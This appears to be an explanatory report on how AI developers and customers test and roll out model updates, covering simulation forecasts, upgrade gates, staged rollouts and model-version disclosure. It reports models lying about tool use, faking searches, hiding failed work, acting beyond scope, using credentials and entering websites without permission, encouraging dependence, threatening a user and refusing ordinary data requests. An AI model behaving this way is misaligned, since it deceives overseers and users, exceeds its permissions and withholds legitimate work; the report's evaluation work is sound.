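| Misbehaviour | Old rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
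| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it believed to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been a useful warning, since the rate of these lies more than tripled. But OpenAI would also have expected emotional dependence to become slightly less common, when it actually became two and a half times as common.

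The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

Across three releases, the method correctly predicted whether harmful content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while the Challenging Prompts got 7 right. However, a company cannot know before a release which changes will be large. Over all 27 cases, the method got 20 right and the Challenging Prompts got 16.

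Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, while the old model's rates, which amount to a forecast of no change, have a correlation of about 0.87.

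In a preregistered test, the simulation did not predict rates better than the assumption of no change. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they had changed less. The method therefore seems most useful when a new model behaves quite differently from the old one. For a minor update, its errors can be larger than the changes themselves.

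The simulation did better on average than estimates based on the Challenging Prompts, and it did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). This result is also weaker than it looks. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After looking, the researchers corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing the simulation with, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. They say the result should not count as confirmation.

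#### New kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later simulated that model's release and found that their audit would have revealed the behaviour before the real release. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new.

With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could expect to notice any new behaviour that occurred in at least 2.9 of every 100,000 answers. At that rate, it would appear about 20 times in the sample, and they assume their audit catches anything that appears at least 10 times. They have little evidence for that assumption, because calculator hacking is the only new behaviour they could test it on, and it was fairly common.

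### What a replay leaves out

The candidate answers only one message, and the old model wrote the earlier replies. In real use, a new model's first answer influences what the user writes next, so a flattering model and its user could reinforce each other's behavior over many turns. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

They also measured how much the old conversations distorted the results. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from conversations with GPT-5.2 and from conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, and compared the rates, which differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Most of the biggest forecasting errors came instead from differences between the test software and the live product. The researchers suspect the main cause was the separate software they used to generate answers, which they have since fixed.

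Replays also can't include uses that don't exist yet. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added a section to GPT-6 Astra's system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Older ChatGPT conversations would reveal little about how such agents behave or what people would ask of them. The researchers warn that their results do not show the method would still work if models' abilities suddenly expanded.

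The conversations a company samples may be out of date even without a new product. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Part of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt and other settings while the model is in use. A forecast for a new model may therefore become inaccurate after a few weeks because of changes the simulation didn't include.

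#### Agents that act on the world

A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. To repeat an old task exactly, testers would have to rebuild those files and services as they were at the time. Running an untested model on the live versions could cause the damage that the test should prevent.

OpenAI's answer is to have a second language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They then had GPT-5.4 compare real and simulated runs and pick the real one. An error rate of 50 per cent would mean that it could not tell them apart. It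 wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them.

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the model behind the simulator, and the researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds against this judge. A different model might detect flaws that GPT-5.4 misses. A realistic simulation can also be inaccurate, because a simulated tool may return a plausible result where the real tool would have reported an error.

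OpenAI already uses the method in its release process. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on internal Codex tasks. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks, and that GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many high-severity warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, whose work may differ from its customers' work.

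#### Very rare harms

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. For a 95 per cent chance, a company would need to simulate about 30 million conversations, or roughly three divided by the failure rate. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 50 times a week.

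Testers can replay fewer conversations if they oversample the kinds where they expect trouble. If they include conversations about biology 100 times as often as these occur in real use, they count each failure there as a hundredth of a failure. This helps only if they have guessed correctly where the danger is. A harm that depends on a new ability may not appear however many old conversations the testers replay, so the researchers recommend separate tests for such risks.

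#### Other people's conversations

The best forecasts depend on private conversations. OpenAI excluded Temporary Chats from its simulation, which users can choose when they don't want to keep a conversation, along with business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. These exclusions mostly protect privacy, but they make the sample less representative. If people prefer Temporary Chats for sensitive subjects, the simulation may underestimate problems with those subjects. To fill that gap, OpenAI would have to reuse conversations that people had reason to think it wouldn't use.

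Outside researchers have no access to this data. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from people who agreed in 2023 and 2024 to share their chats in return for free use of ChatGPT. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations per model were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 per cent of cases, while guessing would be right in 50 per cent. This is a rough check, but outsiders can run it without OpenAI's private data and can use it on other companies' models.

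### The halt of GPT-6.1

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a major release because of its test results. It had planned to put a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and Codex in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

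*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* the model had regressed in two areas compared with its predecessor. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", continuing with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

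GPT-6.1 was also better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Its greater success at finishing tasks may be connected to one of its faults, since a model that persists through obstacles is more likely both to finish a task and to ignore a limit. Beaumont reports that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour. A test that counted only finished tasks would have favoured the new model.

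OpenAI had good reason to test for these faults. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that it had also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it. This early test matters for agents because a model that oversteps its instructions can do damage inside the company long before customers get it.

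The halt is good evidence that comparing a model with its previous version can stop a planned launch, which had not happened with the flattering GPT-4o update. It is weaker evidence about routine updates, because GPT-6.1 was a new flagship model and received far more scrutiny than a change to a chatbot's tone. OpenAI also made the decision alone. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but argues that a private firm should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

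#### A hidden regression in GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, had received access on 26 October, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a regression in an early variant. When SecureBio asked for help evading biological screening with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, that variant rarely refused, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused in the same conditions. Every variant refused with the full safeguards on, so a test of the whole product would have missed the regression.

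The filters had therefore hidden that the model itself had become much less resistant to these requests. They would have protected users only until one failed or someone bypassed it. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant on 6 November that refused every request on the test. A company can catch such losses by comparing versions twice, once as complete products and once with each safeguard switched off.

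It is less clear whether GPT-6.2 fixed the dishonesty that had stopped its predecessor. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report in The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to conceal that its coding work had failed in OpenAI's tests. Owen does not establish which model it was compared with. If it was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released an update that was worse on one form of deception seven weeks after deception had helped to stop GPT-6.1.

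### Upgrade gates for customers

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can't rely on the provider's tests alone. The provider doesn't know, for example, that an extra sentence of explanation in an answer would crash the customer's billing software. Chishti and colleagues propose that customers check a new model version before accepting it, as they would any other part from a supplier.

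The customer first writes a behavioural contract, a list of requirements with measurable limits. It then builds a set of test requests for each kind of risk and runs each request several times, recording the model's identifier and the time. A gate compares the results with the contract and blocks the upgrade if the results for any kind of risk fall outside the limits. The customer can then rewrite its prompts, change its product or stay with another model, and test again.

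In one example, a customer uses a model to write code for its servers. The contract requires that more than 95 per cent of the code for complex database work pass its tests, that all JSON answers be valid, and that a security audit find no violations. Because the gate checks each category separately, better database code can't make up for a new security flaw.

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 programming requests, running each three to five times. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, while tasks with strict formats varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data. For one request with missing information, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. A provider might count the empty output as a safety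 improvement, but a customer whose program expects data would see a failure.

The trial was small and the researchers ran it by hand. They also report that Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, and suggest that Anthropic may have changed its infrastructure without announcing it. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because their repeated runs of the same request sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

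Chance also makes the limits hard to set. Suppose the contract requires a pass rate above 95 per cent on 100 tests, and the new version's true rate is 96 per cent. The version meets the standard, but the gate will block it about 37 per cent of the time. A limit of zero security violations can let through a version that still commits them. If 125 runs (25 requests, five times each) produce no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4 per cent. Chishti and colleagues chose their limits by intuition, and they list the choice of limits and the number of repeated runs among the open problems.

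*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) suggests a way to weigh the benefits of a cheaper or more capable version against its risks. It puts a price on failures such as a mistaken refund and subtracts their expected cost from the value of the system's work. For harms that have no sensible price, such as a severe clinical error, it sets a maximum probability instead. The customer discards every version that exceeds a maximum and compares the value of the rest, so no saving can justify a risk above the limit. But confirming that a version meets a maximum of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test runs without a failure, which few customers could afford for every update.

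Tests can block an upgrade only if the customer can choose whether to switch. Customers who use a snapshot can test its successor until the provider retires the old version. Customers who use an alias can only detect a problem after the update, so they need to have a fallback model ready.

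## Staged rollouts and rollbacks

Chatbot users get an update whenever the provider releases it, and few keep a second model ready. The provider can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to a few people first and keeping the old version available. How well this works depends on how quickly the provider notices a problem, and a small live test will miss some harms.

### One release, step by step

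Suppose a company's new chatbot version has passed every test before release. The company first gives it to a random 1 per cent of accounts. It assigns whole accounts rather than single messages so that nobody switches versions mid-conversation. Another random 1 per cent stay on the old version as a comparison group.

The company then waits for a period that engineers call bake time, while software counts failed requests, slow answers, thumbs-down ratings and content flags, which are automatic warnings that a conversation may break the company's rules. The company may also have another model grade a sample of conversations for particular kinds of misbehaviour.

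The company should write its stopping rule before the release begins. It might halt the rollout if content flags rise by a fifth, or if staff confirm even one case of the model helping someone build a weapon. By the time results arrive, people who have worked on the new version for months will want to ship it, and without a written rule they can easily explain away a bad number.

If nothing triggers the rule, the company expands the release to perhaps 5, 25 and then 100 per cent, and waits again at each step. If something does, the company rolls back by restoring everything it changed, which may include the prompt, routing and filters as well as the weights. It also needs enough servers to run the old version for everyone. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, returning users to an earlier version took about 24 hours.

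Gradual releases are still common. OpenAI's *Release notes* describe a gradual rollout to paying customers of GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast model introduced in October 2026. But customers can't tell from that description whether OpenAI was checking for harm at each step.

### Counting the people exposed

A simple formula gives the harm a bad version does before the company withdraws it:

Extra harm = users × share exposed × added harm rate × time to detection

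Suppose 100 million people each have one conversation a day with a chatbot, and a new version raises the rate of dangerous medical answers from 1 to 2 in 100,000 conversations. If 1 per cent of users have this version for ten days, including the time it takes to roll it back, there will be 100 extra dangerous answers (100,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.00001 × 10). If everyone has it for that long, there will be 10,000.

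A smaller group takes longer to produce evidence, so the smallest possible share may not be best, even if it looks best in the formula. Detecting this doubling reliably takes about 2.35 million conversations with the new version. In the table, the company is assumed to need two more days after detection to investigate and roll back.

| Share on the new version | Time to collect the evidence | Time until withdrawal | Extra dangerous answers |
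|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23.5 days | 25.5 days | 26 |
| 1% | 2.4 days | 4.4 days | 44 |
| 10% | 5.6 hours | 2.2 days | 224 |
| 100% | 34 minutes | 2.0 days | 2,024 |

About 24 of these dangerous answers occur whatever share of users has the new version, because they are part of the evidence that reveals the problem. Staging reduces only the harm done while the company investigates. Reducing the share from 100 per cent to 1 per cent prevents nearly 2,000 dangerous answers, while reducing it from 1 to 0.1 per cent prevents 18 more and takes three weeks longer. The bottom row also makes detection look easier than it would be, because there is no comparison group when everyone has the new version. The company has to compare with earlier weeks, when people may have been asking about other things.

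Staging delays the benefit when the update is an improvement. If the new version halves the rate of dangerous answers from 2 to 1 in 100,000, each day at 1 per cent leaves 99 million people on the worse version, who get 990 dangerous answers that a full release would have prevented. A company may therefore have good reason to hurry a safety fix, although the fix is also an update and may have faults of its own.

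### What a small live test can detect

If a company sees no harmful events in n conversations, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, because at a rate of 3/n the chance of seeing none would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5 per cent. A test of 30,000 conversations with no harmful events is therefore compatible with a rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 harmful ones daily.

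Most harms also occur with the old version, so the company has to compare two rates. For small rates p and q, the number of conversations needed in each group is about:

n = 7.85 × (p + q) / (q − p)²

The factor 7.85 follows from the conventional settings of a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally safe and an 80 per cent chance (the "power") of detecting the difference if it is real. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 conversations per group, and detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000 takes about 2.35 million.

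A large company could collect these numbers. By the same formula, a live test could have detected GPT-5.4's rise in emotional dependence with about 92,000 graded answers each from that model and its predecessor. OpenAI's simulation had failed to forecast this rise.

The formula assumes that the grader never makes a mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, a rise in harmful conversations from 1 to 2 in 10,000 looks like a rise from 11 to 12. The company then needs about 1.8 million conversations per group instead of 235,000. For rare harms, a more accurate grader can help more than a bigger test.

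A small test that finds no significant difference is poor evidence of safety. With 20,000 conversations per group, the company in the first example would expect two harmful conversations from the old version and four from the new one. Chance often produces a gap that size, so the test would usually miss a doubling of the harm.

#### Looking too often

Many staff will check a live test's dashboard every day, and each check increases the chance of a false alarm. If they use the 5 per cent significance threshold every time, two equally safe versions have about a 14 per cent chance of seeming different at least once in five evenly spaced checks, and about a 19 per cent chance in ten. Tracking more measures also increases the chance of a false alarm, which reaches 64 per cent with 20 independent measures each tested once at that threshold.

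A stricter threshold solves this. If the company checks the results five times and requires significance at the 1 per cent level each time, the overall chance of a false alarm stays below 5 per cent, but the full test needs about 350,000 conversations per group rather than 235,000.

A false alarm on a safety measure leads to some delay and an investigation. Stopping a test early because of good results is more dangerous. Thumbs-up ratings arrive by the thousand within hours, so a product team can declare the new version a winner before any rare harm has had time to occur.

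#### Slow harms and vulnerable users

A two-day wait will not reveal a harm that takes a month to develop, as emotional dependence may. The company can keep a small random group on the old version for some months after the full release and compare the groups later, but by then everyone else will have had the new version for months. Frequent updates also make the comparison harder to interpret. At the pace OpenAI changed its free default model in 2026, a three-month test would span about three updates.

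A new version may also harm only a small share of users. Suppose one user in 10,000 is prone to delusions, and the new version pushes a tenth of these people into a crisis. A test on 100,000 users would include about ten of them and produce about one crisis, which would look like chance. The same version released to 100 million users would produce about 1,000 crises. The company may learn more from closely reading the one conversation in the test than from any average, if someone finds it.

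The sample sizes above are also correct only if conversations are independent, but one person's conversations tend to be alike. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 conversations per person and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the required sample rises from 235,000 conversations to about 680,000.

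### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The most expensive recent example of an unstaged update was in ordinary software. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the company sent customers a small file describing new suspicious patterns, and computers that loaded it crashed. The Stack reports that more than 8.5 million computers crashed.

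CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this kind of file, which listed 21 fields, and Falcon, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never looked up the missing value. One of the new patterns required a specific match in that field. When Falcon tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

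CrowdStrike's tests had used a wildcard in that field too. Its automatic checker approved the file because it was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. Four earlier patterns of the same type had worked without trouble, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists this as one reason the company trusted the new ones.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages. Its own staff used them first, then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These stages didn't apply to pattern files, which were meant to counter new threats quickly and which CrowdStrike regarded as configuration data, not code. AI companies can make the same mistake if they test new weights thoroughly but treat a one-line change to the system prompt as a detail.

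CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. If it had started with 1 per cent of the affected machines and taken as long to react, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It would probably have reacted sooner, since crashed computers stop reporting and the company could have noticed that without a statistical test. After the incident, the company introduced a canary stage followed by successively larger groups, with time between them to watch for problems. It also gave customers control over when and where they receive such files.

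### Bing's early tests in India

Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot with a limited group of users before launch, and may have received a clear warning. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Microsoft said it began testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude and had replied to a threat to report it with "No one will listen to you or believe you."

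Mollman's magazine, Fortune, could not verify the replies, but they resemble what other people saw after Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited group in February 2023. In the best-known conversation, the chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Microsoft then capped the length of conversations, saying that very long ones could confuse the model. If the November complaint was genuine, the test had exposed the fault more than two months before the launch, but according to Ben Schmidt, who found the complaint, the Microsoft representative handling it had no idea what was going on.

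#### The dispute over approval

In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running on OpenAI's GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful new models before their first release. According to Microsoft, the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for GPT-4.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 *New York Times* article that he had been told Microsoft tested the new model in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. In the first version of the article, which the NZ Herald also published, Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI models.

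Microsoft withdrew the denial after publication. In the updated article, reposted by JL (2024), Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found a "small flight", or limited live test, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

This settles which model was in the test and when the review happened, but not whether the November complaint concerned that model or what the board knew when it gave its approval. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India or what it had learned there.

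Microsoft limited the number of people exposed by keeping the test small, but a review after the test has begun cannot protect its first users. A limited test also does little to help a company decide on a wider release unless the company knows which version each user had. About a year and a half later, Microsoft's spokesman still gave the wrong answer about which version users had.

### The o4-mini snapshot

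OpenAI's withdrawal of an o4-mini snapshot in June 2025 is a more encouraging case. The update was meant to change only the length of responses, but content flags also rose, and automated monitoring caught the increase within a week. Less than six weeks earlier, OpenAI had depended on user reports to learn how flattering GPT-4o had become.

OpenAI did not publish the size of the rise, the share of users who had the snapshot or the kind of content involved. More flags do not necessarily mean more harm, since longer answers, for example, can give a filter more text to flag. In *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wondered whether the snapshot explained why their request to rewrite something the model had generated had recently kept getting flagged.

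Withdrawing the snapshot was sensible whether or not the flags were justified. Users lost a few days' improvement in response length, while leaving a harmful version in place could have done much more harm. This is also the easiest kind of case to handle, because OpenAI already had an automatic count of what went wrong. A filter for forbidden content might not detect that a model has become more flattering or worse at protecting private information.

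### What a rollback cannot repair

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, but this protected only the computers that had not yet loaded it. Many of the others could not stay running long enough to download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. It took ten days, until 29 July, to get about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations back online.

Bad advice can outlast the version that gave it. Someone who stopped taking medication because a chatbot approved does not start again just because the company restores an older model. If ChatGPT has saved a false belief from the faulty version to its memory of a user, or the user reopens an old conversation, the restored model receives that text and may build on it. A company that trains on its users' conversations also has to remove the faulty version's answers from the training data, or the next version may learn the same fault.

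#### Actions by agents

Agents make this problem worse because they act outside the conversation. An agent may have sent emails, deleted files or changed a customer's database before the company withdraws it. In September 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* reported on a new process at OpenAI for investigating and disclosing such behaviour. If an agent has used credentials (passwords or keys to other systems) without permission, returning to the previous model doesn't lock those systems again or retrieve any data the agent copied. The owners of those systems have to change the credentials and find out what the agent did, which requires a record of every action and the model version that took it.

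Such damage is easier to limit in advance. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under these principles, an agent should stay within the scope the user has agreed to, prefer reversible actions and disclose any that cannot be undone. The principles help only if the model follows them, and the fault in a bad update may be that the model no longer does. A company can also restrict an agent's permissions during the first stages of a rollout, so that a person has to approve any payment or deletion the agent proposes.

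#### Downloaded weights

A company cannot roll back a model once people have downloaded its weights. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for customers to run on their own machines. If someone finds a dangerous fault in such a model, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but the old copies keep working. The developer also has no monitoring of its own on those machines. It can still stage the release by offering the model through its own servers to a growing number of users before publishing the weights.

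On the other hand, nobody can change a downloaded model without its owner's knowledge. A hospital that has tested its copy can keep using that version, which a ChatGPT user cannot do.

#### Attachment to an old model

People can also become attached to a version that the company wants to remove. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it made the new model everyone's default and removed GPT-4o from the model menu. Many users protested, including some who regarded GPT-4o as a companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving 15 days' notice. The model remained available in the API at the time.

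These removals were replacements, not rollbacks, but a rollback may also distress users who have relied on a model for a year. The most attached users may include the people whom a flattering model harmed most, so their protests are poor evidence that the model was good for them. The protests are also a reason to catch a fault like flattery early, before people grow used to it.

Longer notice makes a model's retirement easier for users but keeps the old model in use for longer. In May 2026, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. Such notice periods may suit a model with ordinary limitations. If a company withdraws a model because it is dangerous, however, every extra day of notice adds to the harm, and the company may have to help attached users in some other way.

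### Who bears the risk of learning by release?

OpenAI calls its policy of releasing successive models and learning from their use "iterative deployment". The company believes that laboratory testing cannot reveal all the ways people will use or misuse a model. It also believes that regular releases of somewhat stronger systems give the public and governments time to adapt, whereas a company that developed AI in secret might release a far more powerful system before they were ready for it.

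Microsoft has defended public testing on similar grounds. Its vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios in February 2023, "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). After Roose's conversation with Sydney, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab."

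The evidence from OpenAI's later models partly supports them, since even a simulation based on real conversations missed GPT-5.4's rise in emotional dependence. Developers will still need to monitor models in use, however much they test before release.

Sydney is a weaker example. Microsoft blamed very long conversations, which paid testers could have held. If the complaint from India was accurate, users had also met the same behaviour in a small test before the launch. Even if only the public could have exposed the fault, that would justify a small, closely watched release rather than a quick expansion. OpenAI seems to have recognised this at the time. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft it might take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange responses.

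The main objection to staged rollouts is that the company gains data and a better product, while the people in the first stage encounter the faults. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, told the *New York Times* that he had not signed up for an attitude of releasing things to "see what happens" and fixing them afterwards. The NYU Stern Center prefers that a company keep its products in the laboratory until it has fully tested them and made them safe.

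Taken literally, that standard would prevent the release of any language model, because no finite set of tests can prove one safe. It would also withhold improvements from people using worse models. A company can learn from public use without leaving users to bear all the risk if it limits the first group of users, holds back the most consequential abilities until it has results, and repairs the damage when an experiment goes wrong. Iterative deployment is much easier to justify for a fault like o4-mini's, which a filter can count within days, than for one that harms a few people badly and slowly.

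Competition makes gradual release harder. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the rivalry between AI companies "a race to the bottom" and worried that products were appearing before anyone fully understood their behaviour. The article that quotes her suggests that ChatGPT's release probably pushed other companies to deploy their own models. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT and a month after the new Bing. A company that releases its own models gradually may still cause its rivals to make larger releases.

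## Whether outsiders can tell which model is being served

In 2024 Microsoft had to correct its account of which model had answered users in its small test in India. People outside a company usually know even less about which version they are using. A hospital or regulator can read a published safety evaluation, but also needs to know whether the results apply to the model now answering its questions.

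### The chain of custody

A chain of custody for an AI model links the model that was evaluated to the one that answers customers, much as police records link evidence in court to the crime scene. The developer publishes an evaluation that names the exact snapshot it tested, and the service returns an identifier with each answer to a customer. An outsider then checks that the identifier belongs to the evaluated snapshot and that this snapshot produced the answer.

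The last check is the hardest, because the identifier is only text that the provider's software attaches to the answer. If an engineer loads the wrong weights or edits the system prompt, the software can keep returning the same identifier.

### What nine developers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, covers nine companies that develop models and sell access to them, and seven hosts, which run other companies' models for a fee. Its 29 questions include whether customers can request an exact version and whether the developer repeats its safety evaluation after an update. Four more questions apply only to hosts.

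One person scored every company, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 evidence entries supported the scores. Where every company scored zero, they searched for counterexamples. They did not measure how closely two independent scorers would agree, so a gap of a point or two between companies means little. OpenAI came first with 23 points out of 37, Meta came last with 8, and the average was 16.4.

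| Practice | Developers (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or numbered model identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can request | 5 |
| Lists the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot | 1 (in part) |
| Lets outsiders match an answer to an evaluation | 0 |

Most of these developers publish a good deal about safety, but outsiders can't match it to the model being served. Eight developers keep a changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how existing models behave, and only two point out changes that affect safety. Seven of the nine run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses.

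The scores measure public disclosure, so a company with a low score may keep excellent internal records. Abraham and Bucknall do not accuse anyone of deception.

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample, but OpenAI's system card doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced its safety scores. The card gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while programmers can request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07" through the API. OpenAI's later labels for the August and October versions, "gpt-5-aug-15" and "gpt-5-oct-3", are more precise, but neither matches the API name. Even if they did, an auditor would have to trust OpenAI that the API was running the tested snapshot with the same prompt and filters.

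Anthropic came closest to naming what it had tested. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each of its main model identifiers has referred to one fixed version, and the company stated that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Opus 4.7. However, some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate the danger, but these figures don't describe the product customers get.

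An alias can come to refer to a different model from the one that was tested, even when nobody makes a mistake. DeepSeek documented ten releases behind the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. A company that relied on a year-old test of deepseek-chat could have learned from the release notes, but not from the name, that DeepSeek had since replaced the tested model.

### The same model from different hosts

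Many customers use a model through a host, which can change how the model runs. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose the format it uses for the same weights. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default. Hosts also retire models on their own schedules. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it for another 143 days.

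Replicate, another host, partly solves this problem by identifying each version of a model by a content hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files are altered. Customers can still request an old version by its hash, so an evaluator who publishes the hash with the results tells everyone exactly which files the results apply to. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample.

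A hash covers only the files that go into it, not a filter that the host runs separately. Customers also have to trust the host to run the version they asked for. But Replicate's system shows that no technical obstacle stops the other companies from at least giving the evaluated version a permanent name.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at ICML 2026, reached a similar conclusion about a different sample. The researchers reviewed the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts and found no complete chain of custody at any of them. They also ran four small tests of live services. The first looked for answers that steer the user away from a dangerous subject without refusing outright, which a count of refusals would miss. The second compared DeepSeek V3 at different endpoints, the addresses to which programmers send requests. The third compared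 languages within one service, and the fourth repeated the same questions for 30 days with the randomness turned off.

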